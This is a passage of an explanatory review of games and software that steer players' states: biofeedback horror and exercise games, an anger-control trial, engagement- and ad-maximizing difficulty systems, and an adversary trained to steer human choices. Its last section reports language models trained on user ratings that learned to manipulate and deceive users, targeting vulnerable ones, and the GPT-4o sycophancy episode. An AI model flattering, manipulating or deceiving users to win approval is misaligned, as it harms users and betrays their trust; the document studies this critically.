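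The fixed game may also have been too hard for some players. If so, a permanently easier game could have reduced their workload and improved their mood just as well. The higher share of correct movements is especially hard to interpret, because the adaptive game could slow the music and make a good rating easier to get.

The emotion recognition agreed with expert labels on 81% of 1,400 video frames. The experts judged how players' faces looked, so this figure doesn't measure how well the system matches what players said they felt.

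Zhao and colleagues argue that games should use performance and emotion together, since a player can score well while losing interest. That is a sensible reason to add a sensor, but the all-data version of *Pong* tried this approach without measurably improving the player's experience.

### Eye tracking and a game that gets harder anyway

*Your Eyes Controlled the Game* had a final sample of 51 people, who played a virtual reality training game in which they destroyed colored cubes. In half of the sessions, they also added up spoken numbers. After each one-minute level, either the player or the software judged the level too easy, just right or too difficult. The software based its judgment on eye movements, pupil size, pulse and skin conductance.

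The software's rating matched the player's on only 36.7% of levels, down from 52.3% in tests on earlier recordings. Players rated about 57% of levels "just right", so a program that always gave that answer would have matched more often.

Poor predictions did little damage because of how the game used them. The game started with 2.6 seconds between cubes. A judgment of "too easy" shortened the interval by 0.3 seconds, "too difficult" lengthened it by 0.3, and "just right" shortened it by 0.1 to keep the game from getting stale. If the software had judged every level "just right", the interval would have been 1.9 seconds by the eighth and last level. The actual averages in the four conditions ranged from 1.73 to 1.98 seconds.

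A game that sped up on a schedule could therefore have ended at about the same average difficulty. But it would have sped up identically for every player, whereas the final intervals in the experiment varied considerably between players.

The difference between the software and the players appeared when the players also had to do arithmetic. The software finished at an average interval of 1.73 seconds, while players chose 1.98. The researchers conclude that players underestimated what they could handle, because their performance was about the same after adjusting for difficulty. But the software's most common mistake was to classify a level as too easy when the player thought it was just right, which would speed up the game whether or not the player could handle more.

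Players also destroyed a slightly smaller share of the cubes when the software was in charge (90% instead of 93%). They reported no extra workload, which supports the claim that the software could replace their own choices, but doesn't show that they enjoyed the game more. It also doesn't show that the body sensors were necessary, since no version of the game adapted only to the share of cubes destroyed, which was also available as a signal.

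### When players believe that a game adapts

Just telling people that a game adapts can make them like it more. In *The Placebo Effect in Digital Games* (2015), Denisova and Cairns had 21 people play the survival game *Don't Starve* twice. They told the players that one session used a random map and that in the other an adaptive AI would change the map to suit their skill. Neither session adapted, but players found the supposedly adaptive game more immersive. In a second experiment, 40 people were each given only one of the two descriptions, and the effect appeared again.

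Sensors could strengthen such expectations, since a person wearing electrodes has good reason to think the game is responding to them. Some of the *Pong* players breathed rapidly to see whether the game would change. Their rapid breathing reflected what they expected and also altered the signal the software was interpreting.

Expectation may also have contributed to the results of the dance game. Zhao and colleagues tried to make each adjustment too small to notice, but in interviews, most players in the adaptive group said the system had detected their fatigue or frustration and made the game easier. They may have noticed real adjustments, which the fixed game did not make, or they may have credited the system when a song happened to be easier.

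A sham control deals with this by giving everyone the same sensors and explanation, while one group's game ignores the readings. The random version of *Pong* was close to a sham control, because its players wore the sensors and saw the settings change. But random changes can leave the game badly adjusted, and players may realize it isn't responding to them, so researchers should ask them afterward whether they thought the game was adapting.

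A yoked control copies the changes from another person's session. If Ana's game speeds up after two minutes and slows down after five, Ben's does the same, whatever his own body is doing. Both games have the same changes and the same average difficulty, so a difference between the two players across many such pairs would suggest that it matters whose signals the game follows. Ewing and colleagues suggested this kind of control as an alternative to their manual version of *Tetris*. Croissant's list of the control conditions in the 26 studies includes no yoked control.

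Yoking can also mislead. If Ana is much better than Ben, her changes may make the game far too hard for him, and the sensor will look useful only because Ben's game is such a poor comparison. Researchers can reduce this problem by pairing people of similar skill.

If a game adapts to both score and heart rate, copying Ana's whole session for Ben would also remove the benefit of adapting to his score. A better control would keep using Ben's score and replace only his heart rate with Ana's. If players enjoyed the game just as much with someone else's heart rate, measuring their own would not have made the game better.

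## What happens when the player wants the state changed?

Players often get some of the change they want, but showing that the sensor helped to produce it is harder. People who play a horror game to be frightened, or a training game to learn to calm down, want a particular state for its own sake, so a game that produces it has already given them something they wanted. The *Pong* players, by contrast, had no use for a particular level of skin conductance unless it made the game better.

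The player's goal still needs checking in each case, because sometimes a designer, therapist or parent only assumes that the player wants the target state.

### Fear in *Vanish*

*Vanish* is one of the two games in the Lopes review that targeted emotion alone. The player has to find two folders and then an exit while a creature hunts them through a level the software builds as they play. *Vanishing scares* (Nogueira, Torres and colleagues, 2016) compared two versions of the game that used players' bodily signals with one that didn't. *Development of Biofeedback Mechanisms in a Procedural Environment Using Biometric Sensors* (Torres, 2013) describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail.

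Twenty-four students played all three versions in varying order. A sensor fault spoiled one player's data, leaving 23. To calibrate the software's estimates of arousal and valence, the researchers first had each student listen to relaxing music, search a picture for a character it didn't contain until a screaming face replaced the picture, and watch one funny and one disturbing film clip.

One biofeedback version hid its adaptation. When the player's arousal was high, the creature became less likely to appear, and other events, such as exploding lights, became more likely. When arousal was low, the odds reversed. When valence was low, the game was more likely to generate the rooms the player needed, and hiding places during a chase. Torres describes the aim as a balanced, neutral state, so this version wasn't designed to frighten players as much as possible.

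The other version showed players their state through the character. As arousal rose, the character ran faster but tired sooner, breathed fearfully and had a louder heartbeat. At extreme arousal, the character fainted for a few seconds and might wake up with the creature nearby.

| | No biofeedback | Visible biofeedback | Hidden biofeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion score | 7.4 | 8.1 | 8.7 |
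| Tension score | 6.4 | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| Players who preferred it | 3 | 9 | 10 |

Both biofeedback versions scored significantly higher than the control on immersion and tension. The visible version also raised positive affect from 5.0 to 5.8 and lowered negative affect from 5.6 to 4.7. Torres reports that negative affect was lowest in the hidden version, yet lists a significant reduction only for the visible one. These two results are hard to reconcile, since a test that detected the smaller reduction should also have detected the larger one.

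The names of these scores can mislead. The tension score covers feeling tense, restless, annoyed, irritated or frustrated, so a higher score could mean more fear or more annoyance. The negative affect score mostly covers boredom, tiredness and distraction, so players could report more tension and less negative affect at the same time. The study is therefore better evidence that the game held players' attention than that it frightened them.

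Average measured arousal didn't differ significantly between the versions. The hidden version may still have changed when arousal rose and fell, because a game that alternates scares with quiet spells can leave the average unchanged. One player described being very agitated at first, then relaxing as the pace slowed, at which point the creature appeared and gave chase. But the Director in *Left 4 Dead* produced a similar rhythm without a sensor. A yoked control, in which another player's readings timed the creature, would show whether the player's own arousal mattered.

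Of the 22 players who had a favorite, 19 chose one of the two versions that used biofeedback. Since there were three versions in total, about 15 would have done so if they had chosen at random. Everyone wore the sensors throughout, so the equipment gave players no reason to expect more from one version than another. Still, all but one player noticed differences between the versions, and 12 of the 23 correctly identified every version after the experimenter described the features. Two players felt that the hidden version was condescending or toying with them, apparently because they noticed the map changing behind them.

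These students may not all have wanted to be frightened. Two-thirds had played horror games before, but only 47% said they enjoyed them. Those who liked the genre rated the game 3.9 out of 5 for fun on average, while the others rated it 3.2. The differences in fun ratings between the three versions narrowly missed statistical significance.

### *Nevermind* and the meaning of a fast heartbeat

The commercial game *Nevermind* becomes scarier as the player shows signs of stress, but the biofeedback is optional. A player who connects a heart-rate sensor for this effect has given fairly good evidence of wanting the game to get scarier when they panic.

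It is less clear that the game detects panic. Reynolds, the game's creator, writes in a guest post for the emotion-recognition company Affectiva that the developers originally estimated arousal from variation in the heartbeat and assumed that arousal meant fear or stress. When they added a webcam as an alternative sensor, they set the game to respond to fearful expressions, and the game no longer felt right. They then recorded testers with both sensors and found that raised arousal was more closely associated with anger, disgust and even attention than with fear.

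The developers found a combination of facial readings that made the webcam version behave like the heart-rate version. Matching the two versions didn't make either sensor a better measure of fear. Reynolds doesn't report a trial of whether the game frightens people more, or helps them manage fear better, than the same game without a sensor.

### Calm as a skill in RAGE-Control

RAGE-Control is a game for young people who have trouble controlling their anger. It resembles *Space Invaders*, except that the player must let friendly ships pass. Before each session, the player sits quietly for 30 seconds while a sensor measures their resting heart rate. If their heart rate then rises more than seven beats per minute above that level, their ship fires blanks until they calm down.

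*A "Proof of Concept" Randomized Controlled Trial of a Video Game* (Ducharme, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) tested it with 40 patients aged 10 to 17. All were offered ten weekly sessions of anger control training, a form of cognitive behavioral therapy, and practiced their coping skills on a game at the end of each session. Half played a sham version, with the same heart-rate monitor and the same game, but a ship that always fired normally. The patients, their families and the therapists didn't know who had which version.

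| Outcome | Real game | Sham game | Evidence of a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' own ratings of anger | Fell | Fell | None (P = .34) |
| Aggression, from parents' reports (median change) | −8 | 0 | P = .015 |
| Oppositional behavior, from parents' reports (median change) | −7 | 0 | P = .032 |
| Severity, rated by clinicians (median change) | −1 | 0 | P = .023 |

The researchers chose the patients' own ratings in advance as the trial's primary outcome, and on those ratings the heart-rate loop added no detectable benefit. A boy who joined because he wanted to feel angry less often got no measurable advantage from the real game over the sham, though the real game may have helped if he wanted to stop lashing out.

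Ducharme and colleagues offer a reasonable explanation for this pattern. The blanks start a second or two after the heart speeds up, so players practice recovering from arousal instead of preventing it. The therapists also taught players to use the coping skills after a strong emotion had arrived.

The loop did affect the heart rate it responded to. Median heart rate during play fell by about 1.1 beats per minute with each session in the real-game group and stayed roughly constant in the sham group. Patients whose heart rate fell more also tended to improve more in aggression (a correlation of 0.43) and oppositional behavior (0.38). But these correlations seem to combine both groups. The real-game group had larger drops in heart rate and greater improvements in behavior, which could produce a correlation even if the lower heart rate didn't cause the improvements.

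The results for aggression are less secure than they look from the P values. Before treatment, the median aggression score was 18 in the real-game group and 5 in the sham group. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but a patient who starts at 5 can't improve by 8 points. Five patients in the sham group also left treatment early, compared with one in the real-game group. The researchers collected final ratings from everyone, but the real-game patients may have improved more partly because they attended more therapy.

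The blinding could have failed too. In later sessions, patients showed their parents how to play, and those parents reported on the patients' aggression and oppositional behavior. A family might have noticed that the ship never fired blanks. The paper doesn't report asking families which version they thought they had. Several of the researchers also founded and hold shares in a company that makes this kind of training game.

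Even so, the sham makes this a better test of a loop than most studies in this field. Both groups had the same therapy, the same sensor and nearly the same game, so a fondness for video games can't explain the difference between them. But the real game was harder because its guns sometimes stopped working, and practice at coping with that setback might have helped whether or not it depended on the player's heart rate. A yoked version, in which the gun failed whenever another patient's heart sped up, would test this, though it would be provoking for a child with an anger problem.

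### A horror game that gets easier if you relax

*Code: Terror*, a game about surviving zombies in a mansion, rewards players for relaxing, as the old dragon race did. *Evaluating Player Stress and Motivation Through Biofeedback-Controlled Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment* (2025) describes how a smartwatch sent the game the player's heart rate, voice level and an estimate of their stress. As stress rose, the character's hands shook, the screen darkened and the zombies moved faster. When the player spoke louder, the zombies could see farther.

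The researchers randomly assigned 40 people to two groups of 20. One group played the adaptive game once. The other played with fixed difficulty, took a ten-minute break, and then played the adaptive game.

| | Fixed, first play | Adaptive, first play | Adaptive, second play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest and enjoyment (7 to 49) | 34.7 | 40.3 | 41.3 |
| Pressure and tension (5 to 35) | 27.0 | 30.7 | 31.0 |
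| Players who finished the game | 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

The second group always played the fixed version first, so its improvement could have come from practice. Practice probably mattered a lot, since only six of the 20 newcomers completed the adaptive game, compared with 13 of the 20 who had already played once. The paper nevertheless treats the larger effects within the second group as a sign that the adaptive system had a stronger impact on people who had tried both versions.

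Comparing only first plays avoids this problem. First-time players enjoyed the game significantly more when it was adaptive, so the order of play can't explain the whole result.

But the adaptive game was also harder and more dramatic. The fixed version held the adjustable settings at their minimum, so adaptation could only make the game harder. The screen could shake ten times as fast. Players may have enjoyed the shaking hands, blurred vision and pounding heartbeat regardless of what triggered them. A version that produced the same effects on a timer would have shown whether tying them to the player's stress mattered.

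The evidence that the game calmed people is weak. Players of the adaptive version reported more tension than players of the fixed version. The claim that they were calmer is based on the range between each player's lowest and highest heart rate, which was smaller with the adaptive version. But a player whose heart rate stays between 115 and 125 beats a minute has a narrower range than one whose heart rate varies from 70 to 100, and is unlikely to be calmer. When the same people played both versions, the difference in range wasn't significant.

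The stress estimate is also flawed because half of it came from variation in the time between heartbeats, which the software calculated from ten readings spanning about one second. A heart usually beats only once or twice in that time, so the readings contained very little information about this variation.

These players also probably weren't trying to relax. The researchers told them that heart rate, voice and stress could influence the difficulty, but not how. Players could try to win by relaxing only once they had worked out whether stress raised or lowered the difficulty. Until then, the game could make tense players tenser, as the *Alien Swarm* timer did. The paper also describes *Caroline*, an earlier horror game with the same kind of rule. That game increased players' motivation but had no significant effect on how emotionally challenging they found it.

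### Does the skill last after the game?

A game that trains people to stay calm is useful mainly if they can do it later without the game, whereas a frightening game only has to frighten them while they play. Neither *Vanish* nor *Code: Terror* tested for effects outside the game. RAGE-Control did, to some extent, because parents described how their children behaved at home and the final ratings came two weeks after treatment ended, though that is too soon to show that a habit has formed.

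The trial also measured heart rate only while patients played. In the real game, a low heart rate kept the guns working, so the drop could reflect either a general ability to calm down or skill at this particular game. Recording both groups during a frustrating task with no biofeedback would help distinguish the two. Ducharme and colleagues suggest using heart monitors at home and repeated short questionnaires to see whether young people control their heart rate when they would otherwise have become aggressive.

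Results from other training games are inconclusive. Earlier studies cited by Ducharme and colleagues linked *PlayMancer*, a game that responds to several bodily signals, to better emotional regulation in people with eating disorders or severe gambling disorder. One of those studies found slower breathing and greater heart rate variability across sessions, but no reduction in heart rate. Ducharme and colleagues think this is because the game mostly taught skills and did not explicitly reward a slower heartbeat. If they are right, players learn whichever response the game rewards, so designers have to choose one that will be useful outside the game.

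They also list *MindLight*, a game for reducing anxiety, among those with promising results. Such a game is best compared with an ordinary game that children like just as much, because enjoying a game and getting attention from adults could reduce their anxiety without any biofeedback.

### Exercise at a target heart rate

Steering the player's state is easier in exercise games than in games that aim for fear or calm. Heart rate shows fairly directly how hard the heart is working, and the target can come from exercise guidelines, as it did in *Exerpong*, instead of a designer's guess.

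The *ExerCube* surrounds the player with three screens and has them steer a hoverboard through an underwater race by doing squats, lunges and burpees. A chest strap measures heart rate, and the game changes its speed, obstacles and exercises to keep the player within a chosen range. That range is a percentage of the player's maximum heart rate, which the software can estimate from age:

maximum heart rate = 211 − 0.64 × age

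For a 25-year-old, the formula gives a maximum heart rate of 195 beats per minute, so a target of 80% would be 156. But maximum heart rate varies among people of the same age. If this player's real maximum is 185, the right target is 148, and the game will push them eight beats per minute too high.

Martin-Niedecken, Schwarz and Schättin (2021), in *Comparing the Impact of Heart Rate-Based In-Game Adaptations*, tested whether this matters. Healthy young adults played with targets based on the formula and with targets based on their own measured maximum. The two conditions didn't differ significantly in heart rate, perceived exertion, flow or enjoyment, and the researchers conclude that the formula was suitable for this group. But an average can hide individual errors, and a target that is too high would be more serious for an older player or someone with a heart condition.

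The game adapted in both conditions, so the study can't show whether adaptation is worthwhile. Martin-Niedecken and colleagues describe two earlier experiments that come closer to testing this. In one, older adults played a floor-projected game much like *Exerpong* and spent about 40% more time at the recommended level of exertion than they did in conventional training. This is the outcome that matters for fitness, but the experiment compared the game with ordinary exercise, so the advantage could have come from playing any game.

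The other experiment used *Plunder Planet*, in which children steer a flying pirate ship with their bodies. Here both groups played a game, and the adaptive version beat the non-adaptive one on enjoyment, motivation, flow and the children's physiological responses. But the adaptive version used heart rate to set the ship's speed and the number of obstacles, and performance to set the shape of the track, so the result doesn't show how much the heart-rate part contributed.

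A sudden scare would also raise a player's heart rate but would hardly improve fitness. The software in these games can adjust only the exercise and the race, but a system with a wider choice of events would need to measure physical work as well as heart rate.

### Sympathy for a frustrated player

Most players would like to be rid of frustration, and the simplest remedy is usually to fix the cause. The software in *This Computer Responds to User Frustration* (Klein, Moon and Picard, 1999) offered sympathy instead. It asked people how frustrated they were and used no bodily sensor.

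They told 70 people that they were testing a new web-based game and could win $100. For half of them, the game suffered from fake network delays, during which the character froze while the clock kept running. After five minutes the game stopped, and each person answered one of three sets of questions on the computer:

- **Ignore:** the questions had nothing to do with feelings or technical problems.
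- **Vent:** people could report the delays and describe how they felt.
- **Support:** the program asked how frustrated they were, put the answer into words and checked that it had understood. It then expressed sympathy ("That must feel lousy") and apologized for the computer's part in the experience.

Everyone then played the game again, this time without delays. They had to play for three minutes and could continue for up to 20. *Computer Response to User Frustration*, Klein's 1998 thesis on the experiment, explains that collecting all the treasure would take nearly half an hour, so people were unlikely to stop because they had finished. The researchers had also made the game dull so that few people would keep playing just for fun.

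People who received support played the second game significantly longer than either other group. Letting people vent without support made no significant difference compared with ignoring them. Klein and colleagues conclude that the program relieved people's frustration, which made them more willing to keep using the computer that had caused it.

This is a plausible reading. Participants could leave after three minutes and gained nothing by staying longer, and they didn't report more irritation after using the sympathetic program. Someone who has just had an annoying experience may want a few kind words. The program also let participants correct it when it misjudged how they felt, which none of the sensor-driven games described here allowed.

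But playing time is an indirect measure of relief, and two results show that it is only loosely tied to frustration. First, the sympathetic program also lengthened play among people who had experienced no delays and so had less to be relieved of. They may still have been somewhat frustrated, since the game had real bugs that sometimes left the character stuck at a corner, or they may have stayed because the program had been polite to them. Second, people who had suffered the delays played the second game longer than people who hadn't. Klein and colleagues attribute this to the pleasant surprise of finding that the game now worked. Whatever the reason, the people who had been treated worse stayed longer, so a long session doesn't show that someone has been treated well.

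The less favorable reading is that the program changed how people felt about a problem without doing anything about it. The researchers removed the delays for everyone before the second game, so the experiment doesn't show people putting up with continued delays. But the sympathetic program had no part in the repair. In a product whose delays never end, the same conversation might persuade people to tolerate a fault they would otherwise have complained about or escaped by leaving. Klein and colleagues raise the possibility of misuse or abuse in the abstract of a longer version of the paper.

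A follow-up could distinguish these readings by keeping the delays in the second game for half the players and asking everyone the next day whether they were glad they had kept playing. If the sympathetic program led people to keep playing despite the delays and they later regretted the time, it would have relieved their frustration but left them worse off.

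## What happens when the objective is continued play or user approval?

Games that optimize for continued play usually increase it, but their operators rarely find out whether players are glad they stayed. Training language models to win users' approval has caused clearer problems. One widely used model began to flatter users, and others learned to deceive users in simulations.

This evidence comes mostly from behavior and ratings, not bodily sensors. It helps test whether the worry about state steering is realistic, because few sensor-driven games have combined learning with an objective that could conflict with what the player wants. Commercial systems can combine the two, and they reach far more people than a laboratory study does.

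### Difficulty that keeps people playing

Many games wait until a player seems bored or frustrated and then change the difficulty. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games*, point out that a designer who works this way has no number to maximize, and so can't tell how strong the change should be. They chose to maximize the time a player stays in the game.

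The software models a player's progress as a network of situations, such as a second attempt at level 12. From each situation the player may win, lose and try again, or quit, and the difficulty changes the probability of each outcome. The software chooses the difficulties that keep the player in the network longest. *DL-DDA* (2021), a later paper on difficulty adjustment, describes the objective as the expected number of rounds.

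A made-up game shows what this objective can favor. Suppose the game has ten levels, and players never quit after a win but quit after 10% of their losses. The results depend on how often they win:

| Chance of winning a round | Average rounds played | Players who finish the game |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10.0 | 100% |
| 40% | 12.5 | 25% |
| 10% | 11.1 | 0.2% |

Software that maximizes rounds played would choose the second of these three settings, in which three-quarters of players give up before the end. That could still be the best game, since many people find a game boring if they can't lose. But the software would make the same choice even if players hated that setting, as long as they kept playing.

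Xue and colleagues deployed their system in several Electronic Arts games and observed up to 9% more engagement, with no real effect on revenue. Neither result shows whether players enjoyed the extra time or later regretted it.

### Matchmaking that minimizes quitting

Online games usually pair players of similar skill, on the assumption that people prefer a fair match. Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017), in *EOMM*, propose pairing players so that as few as possible quit. In one popular EA game, they found that the share of players who stopped for at least a week depended on their last three results:

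| Last three results | Players who stopped for a week |
|---|---|
| Loss, loss, win | about 2.7% |
| Win, win, win | 3.7% |
| Win, win, loss | 4.9% |
| Loss, loss, loss | 5.1% |

Suppose Carla has just lost twice and Dev has just won twice. Carla's and Dev's risks of quitting add up to 7.6 percentage points (2.7 + 4.9) if Carla beats Dev, and 8.8 (5.1 + 3.7) if Dev wins. Ignoring draws, the expected total is 8.2 for an even match and about 8.0 for a match that Carla has a 70% chance of winning. The objective therefore favors the uneven match, because a loss is less likely to make Dev quit than to make Carla quit.

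The method calculates a total like this for every possible pair in the waiting pool and selects the set of pairs with the lowest sum. But it relies on a correlation. People who lose three times in a row may be weaker or less committed players, so arranging a win for them might not reduce their risk of quitting as much as the table suggests.

Chen and colleagues tested the method only in a simulation. They used 36.9 million real matches by 1.68 million players to estimate skill and to train a model that predicted whether someone would stop playing for eight hours. The simulation then repeatedly filled a waiting pool, paired the players, drew the results and drew who quit. With 500 players in the pool, the averages over 10,000 rounds were:

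| Matchmaking method | Players who kept playing |
|---|---|
| Fewest predicted to quit | 261.2 |
| Random | 259.7 |
| Similar skill | 259.2 |
| Most predicted to quit | 258.2 |

Across the four larger pool sizes, the new method kept about 0.7% more players per round than matching by skill. In the smallest pool, of 100 players, it kept fewer. The best and worst methods in the table differed by only about 1%, so the choice of opponent had little influence on quitting in this simulation.

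Chen and colleagues calculate that an advantage of 0.7% would grow to 15% over 20 matches. But their simulation drew new players for each round, so it didn't track any player through 20 matches. It also used the same model to choose the pairs and to decide who quit, so it couldn't have shown whether that model was wrong about what makes people leave.

The researchers describe engagement as an objective measure of the player's experience, but they didn't measure enjoyment. Their description is hard to accept when an eight-hour break counts as disengagement, because the player may have been asleep. They cite a matchmaking system by Delalleau and colleagues that predicted enjoyment from ratings players gave after each match, so a more direct goal was available. However, the researchers doubt a game could collect enough ratings.

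The same method could maximize playing time or spending instead, as Chen and colleagues note. A patent that the publisher Activision obtained in 2017 describes a similar method, which matches a novice with an expert who uses an item the novice might then want to buy. Activision said it had not used the method in any game. The patent is weaker evidence than a simulation, and much weaker than a trial with players, because it shows only that somebody thought of the technique.

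### Quests for 25,686 players

In *Matrix- and Tensor Factorization for Game Content Recommendation*, Sifa, Yawar and colleagues (2020) tested a learning system on players of *Trolljäger: Abenteuer in den Trollhöhlen*, a commercial single-player role-playing game. The system recommended which quest to play next.

The players' data form a table with a row for each player and a column for each quest. Most cells are empty because most players haven't tried most quests. Matrix factorization gives every player and every quest a short list of numbers that together reproduce the filled cells, then uses them to predict the empty ones. If a player's numbers are 2 and 1 and a quest's are 3 and 0.5, the prediction is 2 × 3 + 1 × 0.5 = 6.5. Tensor factorization adds another dimension, here time, so the predictions can follow changes in a player's interests.

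The data came from behavior such as health lost and time taken to finish a quest. Lopes and colleagues report that the tests covered 25,686 players. Tensor factorization was best at keeping players and preventing them from abandoning quests, ahead of random, rule-based and simpler learned recommendations. Matrix factorization greatly reduced the share of quests that players failed.

The better method therefore depends on the objective. A player who wants a challenge may not want fewer failures, and a player who returns the next day may have enjoyed the quest or may only want to finish the story. Sifa and colleagues conclude that their system recommended more engaging quests, but they based this only on players' behavior and did not separately measure enjoyment or regret.

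The system also could not do much harm. It could only choose among quests the game already offered, and a badly chosen quest would usually waste a few minutes of the player's time.

### Easier puzzles and higher spending

The most informative commercial experiment is a randomized trial with about 330,000 players. *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games* (Ascarza, Netzer and Runge, 2025) analyzes data from the trial, in which a company changed the difficulty of a free puzzle game similar to *Candy Crush Saga*.

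Players match colored pieces to complete levels. They can pay for extras that make a level easier. From level 40 onward, they meet a "gate" every 20 levels, where they must either wait five days to play higher levels or pay about $1 to continue at once.

The company wanted to keep players who seemed likely to leave. Anyone past level 20 who had played fewer than 20 rounds in the previous week could enter the trial. In the treatment group, the software made pieces of the same color more likely to appear next to each other. It raised this chance most for the least active players, by up to 100% for those who had played no more than five rounds that week. The software recalculated the difficulty every night for the treatment group and kept it the same for the control group.

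The first day gives the cleanest comparison, because later differences in play also changed how much help people received:

| First day of the trial | Usual difficulty | Adjusted difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds won | 36.8% | 50.9% |
| Rounds played per person | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| New levels passed per person | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Players who returned the next day | 29.5% | 32.2% |
| Rounds in which players used extras | 2.3% | 2.0% |

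Over the following 30 days, people in the treatment group were active on about one more day and played about ten more rounds. They also spent more money, although the company had expected an easier game to reduce spending. Ascarza and colleagues estimate that the change brought in another seven or eight cents per player, about four-fifths of it from purchases and the rest from advertising. The estimate is rough, partly because they had to use average industry prices for the advertisements.

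Players bought fewer extras per round, as one would expect with easier levels. But they played more rounds, and those who reached a gate were more likely to pay to pass it. Ascarza and colleagues attribute this to progress. Someone who has just won several levels wants to keep going and is more willing to pay than someone who has been losing.

One can read this result as good for the players, who won more often, got further and chose to return. An inactive player who finds the game fun again may think it was worth spending a dollar.

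But the company had also built the gate that players were paying to pass. Easier levels may have increased players' enjoyment, or they may mainly have made the five-day wait harder to accept. Purchase data doesn't show which happened, and the study didn't ask players whether they enjoyed the game or regretted their spending. Ascarza and colleagues infer lower enjoyment from people playing less, but those people could also have been busy.

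The rule that adjusted the difficulty was fixed in advance, so the software didn't discover a way to raise revenue. Players who had been stuck on a level responded by playing more, but they brought in less additional revenue than any other group the researchers examined. Past spenders brought in more than twice the average. Software that learned to maximize revenue, and could help only some players, would therefore help past spenders before those who were most stuck.

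### A system that learned when to make the game harder

*The Monetization Agent* (Chang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose objective is the total number of advertisements a player watches before leaving the game for good. In the two mobile games tested, players could watch an advertisement in return for help. A harder game makes help more attractive, but it also makes players more likely to quit.

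The software treats each player as one of a few hidden types, which differ in skill and in willingness to watch advertisements. The researchers used data from earlier players to estimate how often each type would win, watch an advertisement or quit at a given difficulty. They then used simulated play to find the best difficulty for each combination of progress and estimate of the player's type. During a real game, the software updates its estimate after every attempt and looks up the best difficulty in a stored table.

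The software arrived at a two-stage policy. It first gives new players easy levels, which keeps them playing while it learns about them. Later, it raises the difficulty for players who seem willing to watch advertisements, but not for those who seem likely to leave.

The researchers randomly assigned new players to this system or to the original difficulty:

| Change compared with the original difficulty | Game A | Game B |
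|---|---|---|
| Total advertisements watched, level 1 | −11.4% | −77.0% |
| Total advertisements watched, level 300 | +18.9% | +3.1% |
| Total advertisements watched, level 1000 | +23.6% | +7.0% |
| Players who reached level 300 | +204.9% | +297.3% |

Part of the increase in the last row could reflect easier levels rather than players preferring the new system. If a level takes two attempts instead of four, more people will reach level 300 without playing any longer. Chang and colleagues don't report time spent in the game, which would be a fairer measure of retention, or ratings, which would be a fairer measure of enjoyment.

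Among the games described here, this is the clearest case of deployed software that learned to make play harder for particular people because the company benefits when they need help. The software didn't estimate frustration, so we can't say that it learned to frustrate them. It may also have improved the game for many players, particularly in the easy early levels. But it raised the difficulty for the people who would watch more advertisements, whether or not they wanted a harder game.

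### Can continued play and enjoyment rise together?

Enjoyment and playing time sometimes increase together. Two smaller studies in the review by Lopes and colleagues measured both. In a follow-up with 80 people, adjusting the difficulty of Nagle and colleagues' zombie shooter to players' personalities increased both enjoyment and playing time compared with a standard form of difficulty adjustment.

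Pfau and colleagues ran a four-week study with 171 players of an online role-playing game. Some enemies followed written rules, while others used a neural network that had learned to imitate players' own tactics. Players kept playing longer against the imitating enemies and reported more interest and enjoyment, along with slightly more tension than against some of the rule-based enemies. But only 30 players answered the questionnaire, and players who disliked the game may have been less likely to respond.

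These results make it implausible that longer play usually signals harm. They also show that researchers can measure enjoyment separately from playing time, at least for a sample of players. A company with 300,000 players could learn much more than these studies show by surveying a small fraction of them.

### An adversary trained to steer choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested whether software can learn to push people toward choices someone else selected. They first trained a neural network to predict people's next choices from records of how people had played simple games. Then, with this network standing in for a person, they used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, rewarding it when the simulated person did what the researchers wanted. After training, the adversary played against real people.

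In one game, people repeatedly chose between two options, each of which sometimes gave a reward. Before each choice, the adversary selected which options would give a reward, but it had to assign both the same number of rewards over the whole game. People still chose the option it was promoting about 70% of the time, compared with 50% if they had no preference.

The adversary did this by assigning rewards to the other option mostly on turns when the person was unlikely to choose it, so those rewards went unseen. Counting the rewards would not have revealed this, because both options were assigned the same number.

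In the second game, people had to press a key for one symbol but not for another. The adversary controlled the order of the symbols, and people made almost 25% more mistakes than with a random order. In the third, people chose how much money to invest with the adversary, which then controlled how much they got back. The researchers trained one version to maximize its own earnings and another to make the earnings equal, and each moved the outcome in the intended direction.

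In the spider experiments, the software had only a few minutes to learn from each participant. Training on a simulated person first avoids this limit. The adversary started with a strategy that already worked on people in general, then adjusted its moves to each person's choices.

These were short, artificial tasks with little at stake, and the researchers told the software which behavior to produce. The experiment shows that software can learn to steer people's choices. It doesn't show that software rewarded for something else, such as playing time, would come to steer people in the same way, or that the method would work on feelings.

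### Language models that learn from users' ratings

Companies train language models partly by rewarding answers that people rate highly. User approval is a proxy for a good answer, just as playing time is a proxy for a good game. A model can raise approval by being useful or by telling people what they want to hear. Researchers call the latter sycophancy.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

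A made-up example shows why training can favor this. Suppose 98 of 100 users give an honest answer 0.8 and a manipulative one 0.2, while the other two give an honest answer 0.5 and a manipulative one 1.0. The average ratings would be:

- **Honest with everyone:** 0.794
- **Manipulative with everyone:** 0.216
- **Manipulative only with the two vulnerable users:** 0.804

The targeted approach gets the most reward, so training will tend to strengthen it if the model can tell the users apart. But the average rises by only 0.01, and someone who checked a random sample of conversations would probably see nothing wrong.

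The users in this study were simulated, and the researchers decided how many would be vulnerable. The results therefore show that training can find and exploit such a weakness, but not how many real people have it.

A case with real users followed in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the updated model praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) that the update also validated people's doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

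OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company believes this weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. But it had changed several things at once, and its account doesn't include an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

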